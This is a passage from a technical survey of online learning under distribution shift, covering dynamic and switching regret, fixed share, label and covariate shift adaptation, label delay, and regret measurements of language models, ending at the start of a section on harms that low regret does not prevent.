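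*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives a similar example, in which the loss is $x^2$ for the first half of the run and $x^2-2x$ for the second. The best fixed $x$ loses $T/4$ more than using the best $x$ for each half, so a learner can have zero regret and still do worse than those two choices by an amount proportional to $T$.

### Comparators that can move

Dynamic regret replaces the fixed comparator with a sequence of predictors $u_1,\ldots,u_T$:

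$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(u_t).$$

If every $u_t$ is the best predictor for its own round, this is the total excess risk from the previous section. Switching regret instead compares the learner with the best sequence of predictors that changes at most $k$ times. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced it for data that fall into segments, each with its own best predictor.

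Interval regret keeps the comparator fixed but lets it start fresh on any stretch of the run. It is the learner's largest regret over all intervals of consecutive rounds:

$$\max_{r\le s}\left[\sum_{t=r}^{s}f_t(b_t)-\min_{b\in\mathcal B}\sum_{t=r}^{s}f_t(b)\right].$$

| Run and learner | Regret | Switching regret, one switch | Interval regret | Dynamic regret, best $u_t$ each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
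| 500 A then 500 B, follow-the-leader | 1.25 | 501 | 501 | 501 |
| 500 A then 500 B, copying | −497.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Alternating, follow-the-leader | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 505 |
| Alternating, copying | 1498.5 | 1499 | 1498.5 | 1998.5 |

Follow-the-leader has high switching regret and interval regret on the first run, where it fails, but not on the second. By the measure in the last column, it looks almost equally bad on both runs.

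### Why there must be a limit on change

No learner can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret against every sequence of comparators. A comparator that changes freely loses nothing, while an adversary that sees $b_t$ can make the learner lose at least one half per round. Even an adversary that ignores the learner and tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B forces an expected loss of at least 500 over 1000 rounds.

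If the adversary tosses the coin only once every ten rounds, it still forces an expected loss of one half at the start of each block, or 50 in total. Sublinear dynamic regret is therefore possible only if the amount of change, which can be measured in several ways, is also sublinear.

- The number of switches, $k$, counts the rounds in which the comparator changes.
- The path length, $P=\sum_{t\ge2}|u_t-u_{t-1}|$, adds up how far it moves.
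- The loss variation, $V=\sum_{t\ge2}\max_b|f_t(b)-f_{t-1}(b)|$, adds up how much the losses themselves change.

In the half-and-half run, the best comparator has $k=1$ and $P=2$, and the losses have $V=2$. Suppose instead that each round is a mixture in which the share of A falls evenly from 100% to zero over the run. The best predictor then changes in every round, so $k=999$, but $P$ and $V$ are still 2. Path length and loss variation therefore suit gradual drift better than a count of switches, which goes up by one for each change, however small.

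Besbes and colleagues prove that if $V$ can grow in proportion to $T$, every learner has dynamic regret proportional to $T$ in the worst case. If $V$ is sublinear in $T$, a learner that knows a bound on $V$ can achieve sublinear dynamic regret.

### What it costs to follow a moving comparator

Zinkevich had already bounded the dynamic regret of gradient descent in terms of path length. The proof again tracks the squared distance between the learner and the comparator. When the comparator moves by $\delta$, this squared distance grows by at most $2D\delta$, where $D$ is the diameter of the learner's set. Adding these increases to the earlier inequality gives

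$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t(b_t)-f_t(u_t)\right]\le\frac{D^2+2DP}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}.$$

A larger step size $\eta$ lets the learner catch up with a change in the best predictor sooner, but also makes it react more to each round. The usual step size, $D/(G\sqrt T)$, gives a bound of order $\sqrt T(1+P)$. Choosing the step size based on a known $P$ gives a bound of $G\sqrt{T(D^2+2DP)}$, which is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$.

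If the environment switches between A and B ten times in 100,000 rounds, then $P=20$. The bound is about 13,900 with the usual step size and 5,800 with the tuned one, while $b=0$ incurs a loss of 50,000.

*Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) proves that no learner can improve on the order $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$. One can see why by splitting the run into $m$ blocks and playing the coin-tossing game with linear losses in each. Each block forces regret of order $\sqrt{T/m}$, for a total of order $\sqrt{Tm}$, and the comparator needs to move at most once per block.

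### Restarting, and where the exponents come from

Besbes and colleagues turn any low-regret learner into one that follows change by restarting it every $\Delta$ rounds. If $R_\Delta$ is the learner's regret bound for $\Delta$ rounds, the dynamic regret is at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{T}{\Delta}\right\rceil R_\Delta+2\Delta V.$$

The first term is the regret against the best fixed predictor in each block. The second covers the difference in loss between that predictor and the best one for each round. If the losses in a block vary by $v$ in total, the best predictor for any one round has a loss within $2v$ of the best predictor's loss in every other round of the block. This adds at most $2\Delta v$ over the block's $\Delta$ rounds. The values of $v$ sum to at most $V$ across blocks, so the total is at most $2\Delta V$.

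Shortening the blocks raises the first term and lowers the second. For convex losses, $R_\Delta$ is of order $\sqrt\Delta$, so the terms balance when $T/\sqrt\Delta=\Delta V$. For strongly convex losses, $R_\Delta$ grows only logarithmically in $\Delta$, so the terms balance near $T/\Delta=\Delta V$.

| Losses | Cost of restarts | Cost of change within blocks | Best $\Delta$ | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
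| Convex | $T/\sqrt\Delta$ | $\Delta V$ | $(T/V)^{2/3}$ | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Strongly convex, up to logarithms | $T/\Delta$ | $\Delta V$ | $\sqrt{T/V}$ | $\sqrt{VT}$ |

Besbes and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for learners that see only a noisy gradient each round. For convex losses, the adversary picks one of two nearly flat functions at random for each block, with slopes that differ by about $\epsilon$. The learner can't reliably tell which function was picked for about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, so the blocks can be that long. Its regret is about $\epsilon$ per round, and the losses vary by about $\epsilon$ per block, so the total variation is about $V=T\epsilon^3$. The dynamic regret is then about $T\epsilon=V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Bounds in $V$ and bounds in $P$ can differ so much because the best predictor can move far while the losses hardly change.

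This lower bound depends on the noise. A learner that sees each loss function exactly can use the previous round's best predictor, which keeps its dynamic regret to at most $2V$ plus its excess loss in the first round. With one patient per round, the learner sees only a noisy sample, and $V$ should measure changes in the underlying risk, not differences between individual patients.

A developer who restarts on a schedule has to guess $V$. In an example from Besbes and colleagues, the developer assumes $V$ is constant when it grows as $T^{1/4}$. The guarantee is then of order $T^{11/12}$ instead of $T^{3/4}$, a tenfold difference over a million rounds.

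### Fixed share, step by step

Fixed share, Herbster and Warmuth's version of exponential weights, follows changes without scheduled restarts. It keeps a weight $w_i$ for each of $N$ predictors, starting at $1/N$. Each round has four steps:

1. Play the weighted average of the predictors.
2. See the loss function, and multiply each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is that predictor's loss.
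3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Replace each weight $w_i$ with $(1-\alpha)w_i+\alpha/N$.

The fourth step is the only addition to exponential weights. It keeps every weight at $\alpha/N$ or above, however badly the predictor has done.

Suppose the pool in the two-environment example is $-1$, $0$ and $1$, with $\eta=1/4$ and $\alpha=0.001$. Over 500 rounds of A, the weight of $-1$ falls to about 0.0008 and stays there. When B begins, the ratio of this weight to the weight of $1$ grows by 65% per round, and after 14 rounds $-1$ has the largest weight of the three.

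Without the fourth step, the weight of $-1$ after 500 rounds of A would be about $e^{-250}$. The learner would keep playing close to $1$ for about 167 rounds of B, then move to 0 and stay there. The table compares total losses. Gradient descent uses a step size of 0.055, tuned for $P=2$.

| Learner | 500 A then 500 B | Alternating A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed predictor | 500 | 500 |
| Follow-the-leader | 501 | 505 |
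| Copying the last round | 2.5 | 1998.5 |
| Follow-the-leader, restarted every 50 rounds | 10 | 564 |
| Gradient descent, step 0.055 | 23 | 529 |
| Exponential weights on −1, 0, 1 | 501 | 501 |
| Fixed share on −1, 0, 1 | 25 | 502 |

The restarted learner benefits here from a restart that happens to coincide with the change. If the change came in the middle of a block, the learner would lose about 36. Fixed share does well on both runs, helped by a pool that contains the best predictor for each.

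The guarantee follows from an equivalence that *Lecture 10 Scribe Notes* (2015) use to introduce the algorithm. One could run exponential weights on all $N^T$ sequences of predictors, treating each sequence as a single expert. Fixed share does the same thing with only $N$ weights, if the starting weight of a sequence shrinks by a factor of about $\alpha/N$ for each switch. The earlier proof for exponential weights then bounds the switching regret, for a loss with enough curvature, by

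$$\frac1\eta\left[\ln N+k\ln\frac N\alpha+(T-1-k)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\right].$$

In the example, this is about 8 for a comparator that never switches and 40 for one that switches once. Each switch adds about 32. The learner never has to work out when the switches occurred.

For losses between 0 and 1 without curvature, the regret bound against a comparator that switches predictors $k\ge1$ times is of order $\sqrt{kT\ln(NT/k)}$, where $N$ is the number of predictors and $T$ is the number of rounds. The hospital choosing among ten diagnostic models had a regret bound of 34 over 1000 patients against the best single model. The bound rises to about 79 against a comparator that switches models once, and to about 200 against one that switches ten times.

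The minimum weight also limits interval regret, which Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) treat as closely related to competing with the best sequence. Each predictor in the pool has a weight of at least $\alpha/N$ whenever an interval starts, so the learner's regret relative to the pool is at most about 34 on any 500 rounds of the example.

### Adapting to an unknown amount of change

The best $\alpha$ is about $k/T$ and the best step size for gradient descent depends on $P$, but neither is known in advance. Ader, a method by Zhang and colleagues, runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and combines their predictions by exponential weights. Six copies are enough for 1000 rounds and eleven for a million. Ader achieves the optimal order $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$ for every comparator sequence at once. For the run with ten switches in 100,000 rounds,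 its bound is about 9900, between the figures for the usual and the tuned step.

Work from 2026 improves on this when the losses change little. For smooth losses, Yu and Zhao reach a dynamic regret of order

$$\sqrt{(1+P)(1+P+V^{\text{grad}})}$$

without knowing $P$, where $V^{\text{grad}}$ is the sum of squared changes in gradient. In the half-and-half run, $P=2$ and $V^{\text{grad}}=4$, so the expression is 4.6, compared with 55 for $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$. (Both leave out constants.)

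*Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a bounded set of predictors and for limits, set in advance, on the size of the gradients or the smoothness of the losses. It measures the change in gradients only along the comparator's path, because the largest change over an unbounded set could make the bound useless.

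All these methods adjust convex parameters a little at a time. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching Under Distribution Drift* (Srikanth and Aggarwal, 2026) instead combines learners that start at different times, which also works for neural networks. The paper applies this to flow matching, which trains a model to generate data by gradually transforming random noise. The data drift, and the developer must deploy a model each round before seeing that round's batch.

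The algorithm divides the run into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and assigns one learner to each piece. In a run of 1000 rounds, at most 11 learners are active at a time. Each active learner fits a model to the data since the start of its piece, and refits as the amount of data doubles. A learner that has just started uses the longest-running learner's model. The algorithm deploys one of the current models at random, with probability proportional to its learner's weight. When the new batch arrives, the algorithm scores all the current models on it and raises the weights of learners whose models did better than average. Inactive learners' weights don't change. Learners with long histories have the advantage when the data have been stable, but newer ones soon do better after a change.

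Let $W$ be the total Wasserstein distance that the data distribution moves over the run. The dynamic regret is of order $T^{1/3}W^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors and errors from fitting and approximation, and no method can improve on this order. The exponents come from balancing two terms, as before. Relearning from scratch every $\Delta$ rounds adds about $T/\Delta$ to the regret. If the data drift at a steady rate, they move by about $W\Delta/T$ within each block. With squared error, a slightly outdated model has an excess risk proportional to the square of that movement, so drift adds about $W^2\Delta^2/T$ over the whole run. The two terms are equal when $\Delta=(T/W)^{2/3}$.

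The learner does not need to know $W$, but the analysis assumes that the drift does not depend on the learner's choices and that training finds a network close to the best fit for its data. The second assumption makes training the same kind of oracle that Suggala and Netrapalli used for noisy ERM.

### Learners that cannot profit from a change

Exponential weights lost about 501 in the half-and-half run, almost the same as the best fixed predictor. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, show that this is typical of a large family of algorithms. They study how far below zero regret can go, whereas most researchers study how high it can get.

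The regret of follow-the-leader can't be negative. As shown in an earlier section, it is the sum of $F_t(b_t)-F_t(b_{t+1})$, where $F_t$ is the total loss through round $t$ and $b_{t+1}$ minimizes $F_t$, so every term is zero or more. The same result holds for follow-the-regularized-leader, which adds a fixed penalty to the past losses before minimizing. Exponential weights with a constant learning rate is an example of follow-the-regularized-leader, provided the learner draws one predictor at random or the losses are linear.

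If the learning rate falls over time, the regret can be negative, but not by much. For one standard version with $N$ predictors and losses between 0 and 1,

$$-\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln N}\le R_T\le\sqrt{T\ln N}.$$

With ten predictors and 1000 rounds, the learner's total loss is at most 24 lower than that of the best fixed predictor. Guzmán and colleagues also found the sequence most favorable to the learner when there are two predictors, each either right or wrong in each round. One predictor makes all its mistakes in the first half and the other in the second, apart from two rounds in the middle where neither errs. Even then, the learner beats the best fixed predictor by only an amount of order $\sqrt T$, whereas a comparator that could switch predictors would beat it by about $T/2$.

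So if a moving comparator's loss is 500 lower than the best fixed predictor's, these learners have a dynamic regret of at least about 476, whatever their upper bound on regret.

A learner can adapt faster to a change by using only the slopes of past losses at the points it played, instead of the full losses. Guzmán and colleagues test this linearized version on squared error, with $T/2$ zeros followed by $T/2$ ones. Its regret is at most $-3T/64$ plus a term of order $\sqrt T$. During the run of zeros, the slope is close to zero once the prediction is, so further zeros add little to the total that the ones must later offset. In the full-loss version, each further zero adds as much evidence as the one before. The linearized version has a weaker upper bound on regret, of order $\sqrt T$ instead of $\log T$.

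Restarting can also bring regret far below zero. Guzmán and colleagues point this out for the doubling trick, in which a learner that does not know $T$ restarts after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Gradient descent with a constant step has a regret of about $-477$ in the two-environment example, because the influence of a past round shrinks by 5.5% with every new round.

Being unable to beat the best fixed predictor has the advantage of keeping error rates similar across groups, which is why researchers first studied it. Suppose each of ten predictors has equal error rates on two groups of patients, and the hospital runs a separate learner for each group. If one learner could exploit changes that were absent from the other group, the hospital's error rates would be unequal even though each predictor was fair. With the falling learning rate, the rates can differ by at most $\tfrac32\sqrt{(\ln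 N)/n}$, where $N$ is the number of predictors and $n$ is the size of the smaller group. For ten predictors and 1000 patients in the smaller group, that is about 7 percentage points.

### Choosing how far the comparator may move

The best choice for each outcome is the most demanding comparator, but not necessarily the best one. If each round is independently A with probability 0.9, $b=0.8$ always has the lowest expected loss, 0.18. Its expected dynamic regret against that comparator is still 180 over 1000 rounds, although the environment hasn't changed and no learner could expect to do better. The copying learner, which tries to follow the best choices, loses 2 whenever an outcome differs from the one before. This happens in 18% of rounds, so its expected loss is 0.36, twice that of $b=0.8$. Zhang and colleagues also object that this comparator leads to overfitting when the losses are random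 samples from one distribution.

Their alternative is a bound that holds for all comparator sequences at once, with a charge for movement. In *New Results on Universal Dynamic Regret Minimization for Learning and Control*, Wang calls this universal dynamic regret. The learner's total loss is then at most

$$\min_{u_1,\ldots,u_T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(u_t)+\text{charge for the movement of }u_1,\ldots,u_T\right].$$

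Nobody has to choose in advance how often the comparator may change. In the fixed share example, each switch adds about 32 to the bound, so a switching comparator improves the bound only if each switch reduces the comparator's loss by more than that. In the half-and-half run, one switch reduces the loss by 500. When A and B alternate, a switch reduces it by at most about one half, so the bound is smallest for the fixed predictor, $b=0$, and the guarantee is close to an ordinary regret bound.

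The fixed comparator seems adequate for software that stays at one hospital with a stable population, and the learner can use all its past data. Switching regret fits better for software that moves between a few hospitals. It allows the correct labels to change with the hospital, unlike the epoch dimension, which assumes one labeling rule throughout. An auditor can check interval regret on any month or quarter without first deciding when the changes occurred, though on a short interval the bound may exceed any loss the learner could suffer.

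Frequent, unpredictable change remains a problem with all of these comparators. As the environment changes more often, the bound's penalty for changing the comparator eventually exceeds the reduction in loss from following the environment. The bound then guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as some predictor that hardly changes, and that predictor may be bad in every environment.

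## How well do low-regret learners do on real shifting data?

Regret bounds usually assume that the learner receives the loss function after each round, but deployed software often receives only inputs. For example, a hospital has a new X-ray immediately, but the confirmed diagnosis may take weeks or never reach the developer. A learner on real data therefore has to handle late or missing labels as well as distribution shift.

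### Estimating the loss without labels

Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the cases within each class look the same as before. For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but flu patients have the same symptoms. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that under label shift a developer can estimate a classifier's error rate from unlabeled cases.

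Suppose that on labeled held-out data a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. If a share $q$ of new patients is sick, it flags a share

$$0.9q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.7q.$$

If it flags 34% of this month's patients, then $q=(0.34-0.2)/0.7=0.2$. Its error rate is $0.1\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=18\%$, and the calculation used none of this month's diagnoses.

With more classes, the developer needs the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability of predicting class $j$ when the true class is $i$. If $\alpha$ lists how often the classifier predicts each class, then $\alpha=C^\top q$, and inverting the matrix gives $q=(C^\top)^{-1}\alpha$.

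The formula also works for a single patient. A flagged patient gives the estimate $(1-0.2)/0.7\approx1.14$ and an unflagged one gives $-0.29$. Neither is a possible share, but their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.2. Because the error rate of any fixed classifier is linear in $q$, these estimates also give an unbiased estimate of its loss.

Each estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.68 here, but averaging 1000 of them reduces that to 0.02. If the classifier instead flagged 60% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.1, and the average of 1000 estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.16.

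A more serious problem is that the label shift assumption may not hold. Suppose a new scanner makes the classifier flag 30% of healthy patients. If 20% of patients are sick, the classifier then flags 42% of all patients, and the formula overestimates the sick share as 31%. The flag rate alone isn't enough to detect this error.

### Turning the estimates into updates

Once the class shares are known, the software corrects the predictions with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each class's predicted probability by that class's new share, divides by its share in the training data, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. If half the training patients were sick and only 20% are now, a predicted 60% chance of disease becomes 27%.

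Wu and colleagues let the learner choose the vector $p$ of shares used in this correction, and the comparators are all the fixed choices of $p$. Each round of their main algorithm has four steps:

1. Predict the new case's label using the current $p$.
2. Convert the original classifier's prediction into an estimate of the class shares.
3. Use that estimate and the held-out data to estimate how the error rate changes with $p$.
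4. Take a small gradient step, and move to the nearest valid set of shares if necessary.

On a finite held-out set, the error rate changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The researchers either compare error rates at nearby values of $p$ or replace the error rate with a smooth loss, the probability that the classifier assigns to wrong labels.

If the loss is convex in $p$ and its estimated gradients have length at most $L$, the expected regret is at most $L\sqrt{2T}$. In practice the loss was only approximately convex. A second algorithm, Follow The History, sets $p$ to the average of all past estimates. This is close to follow-the-leader if the original classifier's probabilities are accurate.

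### Results on simulated and real label shift

For the simulated shifts, Wu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and drew a stream of 100,000 test images. They used two mixes of classes, one with 55% dogs and 5% of each other class, and the other with 55% cats. The stream kept to the first mix, moved gradually from one to the other, or alternated between them in blocks.

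The real data were computer science papers on arXiv, in 23 categories. The classifier learned from the abstracts of the oldest half of the papers, and the test stream was the newest quarter, 58,437 papers in order of submission. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Method | Constant mix | Gradual shift | Blocks of 1000 | Blocks of 10,000 | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.43 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 | 27.21 |
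| Best fixed reweighting | 7.78 | 10.24 | 10.24 | 10.24 | 25.56 |
| Follow The History | 7.68 | 10.36 | 10.25 | 10.33 | 25.62 |
| Average of last 1000 estimates | 7.74 | 9.52 | 11.16 | 7.84 | 26.09 |
| Gradient descent, smooth loss | 7.78 | 9.75 | 10.21 | 10.05 | 25.70 |

Gradient descent and Follow The History both either beat the best fixed reweighting or came within 0.15 percentage points of its error rate, as the theory predicts. On the arXiv data, gradient descent made about 80 more errors than the best fixed reweighting, while the unadapted classifier made about 960 more.

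The average of the last 1000 estimates has no such guarantee. With blocks of 10,000, its regret was about $-2400$, because it could follow each change. With blocks of 1000, its regret was about $+920$, because during the first half of each block most of its window still came from the other mix, so it corrected in the wrong direction.

On arXiv, fixed windows of every length tested did worse than the best fixed reweighting. A window of 100 had done well on several of the simulated shifts, but on arXiv its error rate was 30.14%, worse than not adapting at all. The simulated streams were easier in at least two ways. All their images came from one test set, so label shift held exactly, whereas the vocabulary of a research field changes over the years. The CIFAR-10 classifier also made fewer errors and had fewer classes to separate, which probably made the estimated class shares less noisy.

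### Following class shares that keep changing

A fixed reweighting is a weak comparator if the class shares keep changing. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) bounds dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a reweighting that uses the true shares in every round. Bai and colleagues (2022) had already bounded dynamic regret for this problem, but their method retrains the classifier and needs a loss that is convex in the classifier's parameters. The 2023 method leaves the original classifier unchanged, so it also works with decision trees and deep networks.

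It treats the one-case estimates as noisy measurements of a moving quantity and combines running averages that start at different times. Short averages are noisy and long ones are out of date, the same trade-off as in choosing how often to restart a learner. If the shares change by a total of $V$ over the run, the dynamic regret is of order

$$T^{2/3}V^{1/3}+\sqrt T.$$

The learner doesn't need to know $V$, and no algorithm can improve on this order by more than logarithmic factors. In the gradual CIFAR-10 shift, $V=1$, so the first term is about 2150, or 0.02 per round. With blocks of 1000, $V=99$ and the first term is about 0.1 per round, as large as the error rates in the table. These figures leave out constants, but they suggest that the bound isn't very informative for shifts that frequent.

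Baby and colleagues report that their methods often improved accuracy by 1–3%. When labels did arrive after each prediction, they found that a simple method that kept training one model was competitive with retraining from scratch every round, with a fifteenth of the computation.

### When the inputs change instead

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. The standard remedy is to run ERM with each training case weighted by how common such cases are now, divided by how common they were in the training data. If patients over 70 were 20% of the training data and are now 40% of the hospital's patients, each of them gets a weight of 2 and each younger patient gets a weight of 0.75.

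In *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate these weights from a stream that may supply only one unlabeled input per round. One version trains a logistic model to distinguish current inputs from training inputs, and uses its odds to estimate how much more common an input has become. Several copies of the model use different lengths of history, and a second algorithm combines them, so the user does not need to know how fast the inputs are changing.

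If $V$ now measures the total change in the input distribution, the weight estimates have a dynamic regret of order $T^{1/3}V^{2/3}$ on their own loss, up to logarithmic factors. The average error in the weights is at most about the square root of the average regret per round. The predictor's average excess risk is therefore of order $(V/T)^{1/3}$, plus a term for the limited training data. Over $T$ rounds the first term adds up to $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, the same rate as for label shift. Zhang and colleagues find that even seeing the labels after each prediction could hardly improve this rate.

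The guarantee requires a limit on how much more common any input can become, so it does not cover images from a scanner absent from the training data. Reweighting is also useful mainly for simple models. A large model with enough data could learn the correct prediction for every input, and reweighting would then not help when the mix of inputs changes.

### Combining networks trained on different stretches of history

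If labels arrive after every batch, the learner can keep training the network itself, but it still has to choose how much old data to use. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wrapper called AWE (accuracy-weighted ensemble) that makes this choice for any training method. AWE uses the method as a black box, only starting copies of it at different times, and does not require convexity.

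Like the flow-matching algorithm in the previous section, AWE divides the run into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and trains a separate copy of the network on each piece, so only a few copies are active at once. It adds a second set of pieces, each starting halfway through a piece in the first set. If the distribution last changed some time ago, at least one active copy has trained on at least a quarter of the data since the change and on none from before it.

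To find that copy, AWE sets aside part of each labeled batch for testing. It estimates each copy's current accuracy from the latest test cases, then keeps doubling the length of history it uses while the longer and shorter estimates agree within sampling error. It averages the copies' outputs, weighted by their estimated accuracies, and deploys either this ensemble or the best single copy, whichever has the higher estimated accuracy.

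The tests used satellite images (FMoW), HuffPost articles and arXiv papers, each divided into time steps. Baby and colleagues applied AWE to five training methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and compared it with SAOL, an older wrapper with a regret guarantee on every interval. The table gives the range of changes in average accuracy across the five methods, in percentage points. In the last column, each method at each time step is counted separately.

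| Data | Time steps | Change with AWE | Change with SAOL | Steps where AWE helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 15 | +0.55 to +3.24 | −6.16 to −2.98 | 63 of 75 |
| HuffPost | 6 | +0.70 to +1.10 | −0.70 to +0.71 | 26 of 30 |
| arXiv | 15 | +0.13 to +1.67 | −3.97 to −1.16 | 60 of 75 |

AWE's gains are modest but consistent. SAOL's failures illustrate that a regret bound can guarantee little over a short run. Its bound on regret per round over an interval of $n$ rounds is of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.26 for 15 rounds, far larger than the differences in accuracy being compared. AWE's bound shrinks with the number of test cases instead of the number of rounds. With 1000 test cases in each of 15 rounds, it is of order $1/\sqrt{15{,}000}$, or 0.008. This bound covers only the choice among the copies, and how well each copy learns depends on the training method.

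### The best fixed network is hard to find

The AWE experiments compare each training method with and without the wrapper, so they do not measure regret. Measuring it would require finding the best fixed network in hindsight, and no one knows how to do that for deep networks. The researchers could train a network on the whole stream afterward and use it as the comparator, but some other fixed network might do better. Measured regret would then be too low, and the worse the comparator was trained, the better the learner would look.

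A very large network raises a different problem. It could memorize every label in the stream, which would make regret almost equal to total loss. Wu and colleagues avoid both problems by allowing only reweightings of one classifier. So even if regret is low in their experiments, a different fixed classifier might have done much better on the newer papers.

### Late labels and labels that come in bursts

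Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured how late labels affect accuracy. One of their streams, CLOC, has 39 million photographs in the order people uploaded them, and the network must identify where each was taken. Its accuracy was 20.2% with immediate labels and 11.7% when they arrived 100 steps late. A delay of ten steps caused about half of this drop. Each step has 128 photographs, so a ten-step delay is only 1280 photographs, which seems too few for the world to have changed that much.

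A more likely cause is that consecutive photographs often have the same label, perhaps because people upload pictures from one trip together. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested predictions based only on earlier labels, without the images. On CGLM, a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, repeating the previous label was right 50% of the time. On CLOC, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time.

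Networks can learn to do this too. Hammoud and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network on the most recent CGLM photographs. The network scored 82% on the next photographs in the stream but only 5% on held-out photographs from the whole period.

They propose scoring each network on photographs slightly further ahead, at the shortest distance where the rule that ignores images does no better than chance. That distance was 256 photographs for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. On this measure the retrained network lost about 70 points on CGLM, and networks trained on a random sample of past photographs did better.

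Scoring a network 256 photographs ahead is the same as delaying its labels by 256 photographs. This fits the delay experiment on CGLM, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points with a delay of 640 photographs and by 9.4 points with a delay of 6400. Much of the drop in accuracy that seems to come from slow adaptation may therefore come from the loss of a shortcut.

Using bursts is legitimate if they also occur after deployment and the labels arrive in time. During a flu outbreak, a hospital should expect the next patient to have flu. But a high score on the next case does not mean that a network has learned to classify the images, and copying the previous label is useless when diagnoses take weeks. Copying can also produce very negative regret, because no fixed predictor can do it.

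Csaba and colleagues also tested methods that use the newer, unlabeled photographs. Given the same amount of computation, standard methods mostly did no better than training on the late labels alone. Their method retrains on old labeled photographs that resemble the newest unlabeled ones. With labels 100 steps late, it recovered 87% of the accuracy lost to the delay on CGLM and 16% on CLOC.

Training time causes a further delay. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), the stream keeps moving while a model trains, so slow methods miss some of the data. Simple replay, which mixes stored past examples into each update, did better than every other method tested.

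### Regret measurements for language models

A language model can also act as the learner if it is given past losses as text and asked to choose the next action. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and other models of that time this way, asking every round for the probability of each of two actions. They looked for sublinear regret by checking whether regret per round fell in more than half of the rounds, and by fitting a power of $t$ to total regret.

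The models passed on most sequences. In a run of 500 rounds with random losses and a summarized history, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as $t^{0.85}$, compared with $t^{0.60}$ for follow-the-regularized-leader. But passing doesn't establish sublinear regret. If regret were $5+0.1t$, regret per round would fall every round and the fitted power would be below 1, but regret would still grow linearly.

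GPT-4 did well when the better action alternated, because it recognized the pattern. It did badly when Park and colleagues added noise to the alternation, and when they checked its probabilities before setting the losses, then gave the action it was more likely to choose a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0. They could not rule out linear regret in either case. They then trained small transformers directly to minimize regret, and these had sublinear regret on both sequences.

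*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) still describes regret minimization as unsolved for current language models. But the evaluations it cites are from 2024 and 2025, so they may not apply to the models now in use.

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) studies when a model trained only to predict the next outcome would also have low regret against an adversary. Accurate predictions give low regret on data like the training data, but an adversary can exploit a model trained only on alternating outcomes. If the model can use the whole history, a tiny change to its predictions fixes this. This is possible because a learner can follow the model until its regret becomes unusually large, then switch to exponential weights, and it would almost never switch on data like the training data.

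Other measurements use easier settings or a different comparator. In *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), the learner chooses among options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Letting the language model estimate each option's value generally gave equal or lower regret than letting it choose directly. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) is closer to the hospital with ten diagnostic models. Its method selects a language model for a stream of questions while obtaining correct answers for only a few of them. On four question sets, its regret was 1.97 to 2.51 times lower than that of the best rival method. The comparison favors the new method because it uses labeling budgets at which that method already identifies the best model with high confidence.

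*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the idea to training. A sampler picks which data source to train on next, much as the weight player does in group DRO, but it gets new information only from the current small batch. Its information about the other sources goes out of date as the model changes, so the paper measures dynamic regret.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) defines "regret" as the points a model loses on a question by making the wrong choice between answering alone and consulting an expert. Training reduced this from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. The best choice can vary by question, so the measure is closer to excess risk than to regret against a fixed predictor.

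## When does low regret fail to prevent serious harm?

Regret is a learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor on the same sequence. This measure makes sense only if good rounds can make up for bad ones and the sequence would have been the same whatever the learner did. The first condition can fail when software makes decisions that kill people, and the second when its decisions change what happens next. In either case, a learner with very low regret can do serious harm.

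### One failure that ends the run

Suppose software controls a chemical plant, and its chance of causing an explosion on day $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. The best fixed controller never causes one. If an explosion has a loss of 1 and we treat each day as a fresh start, the expected regret over 1000 days is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1{1001}\approx6.5.$$

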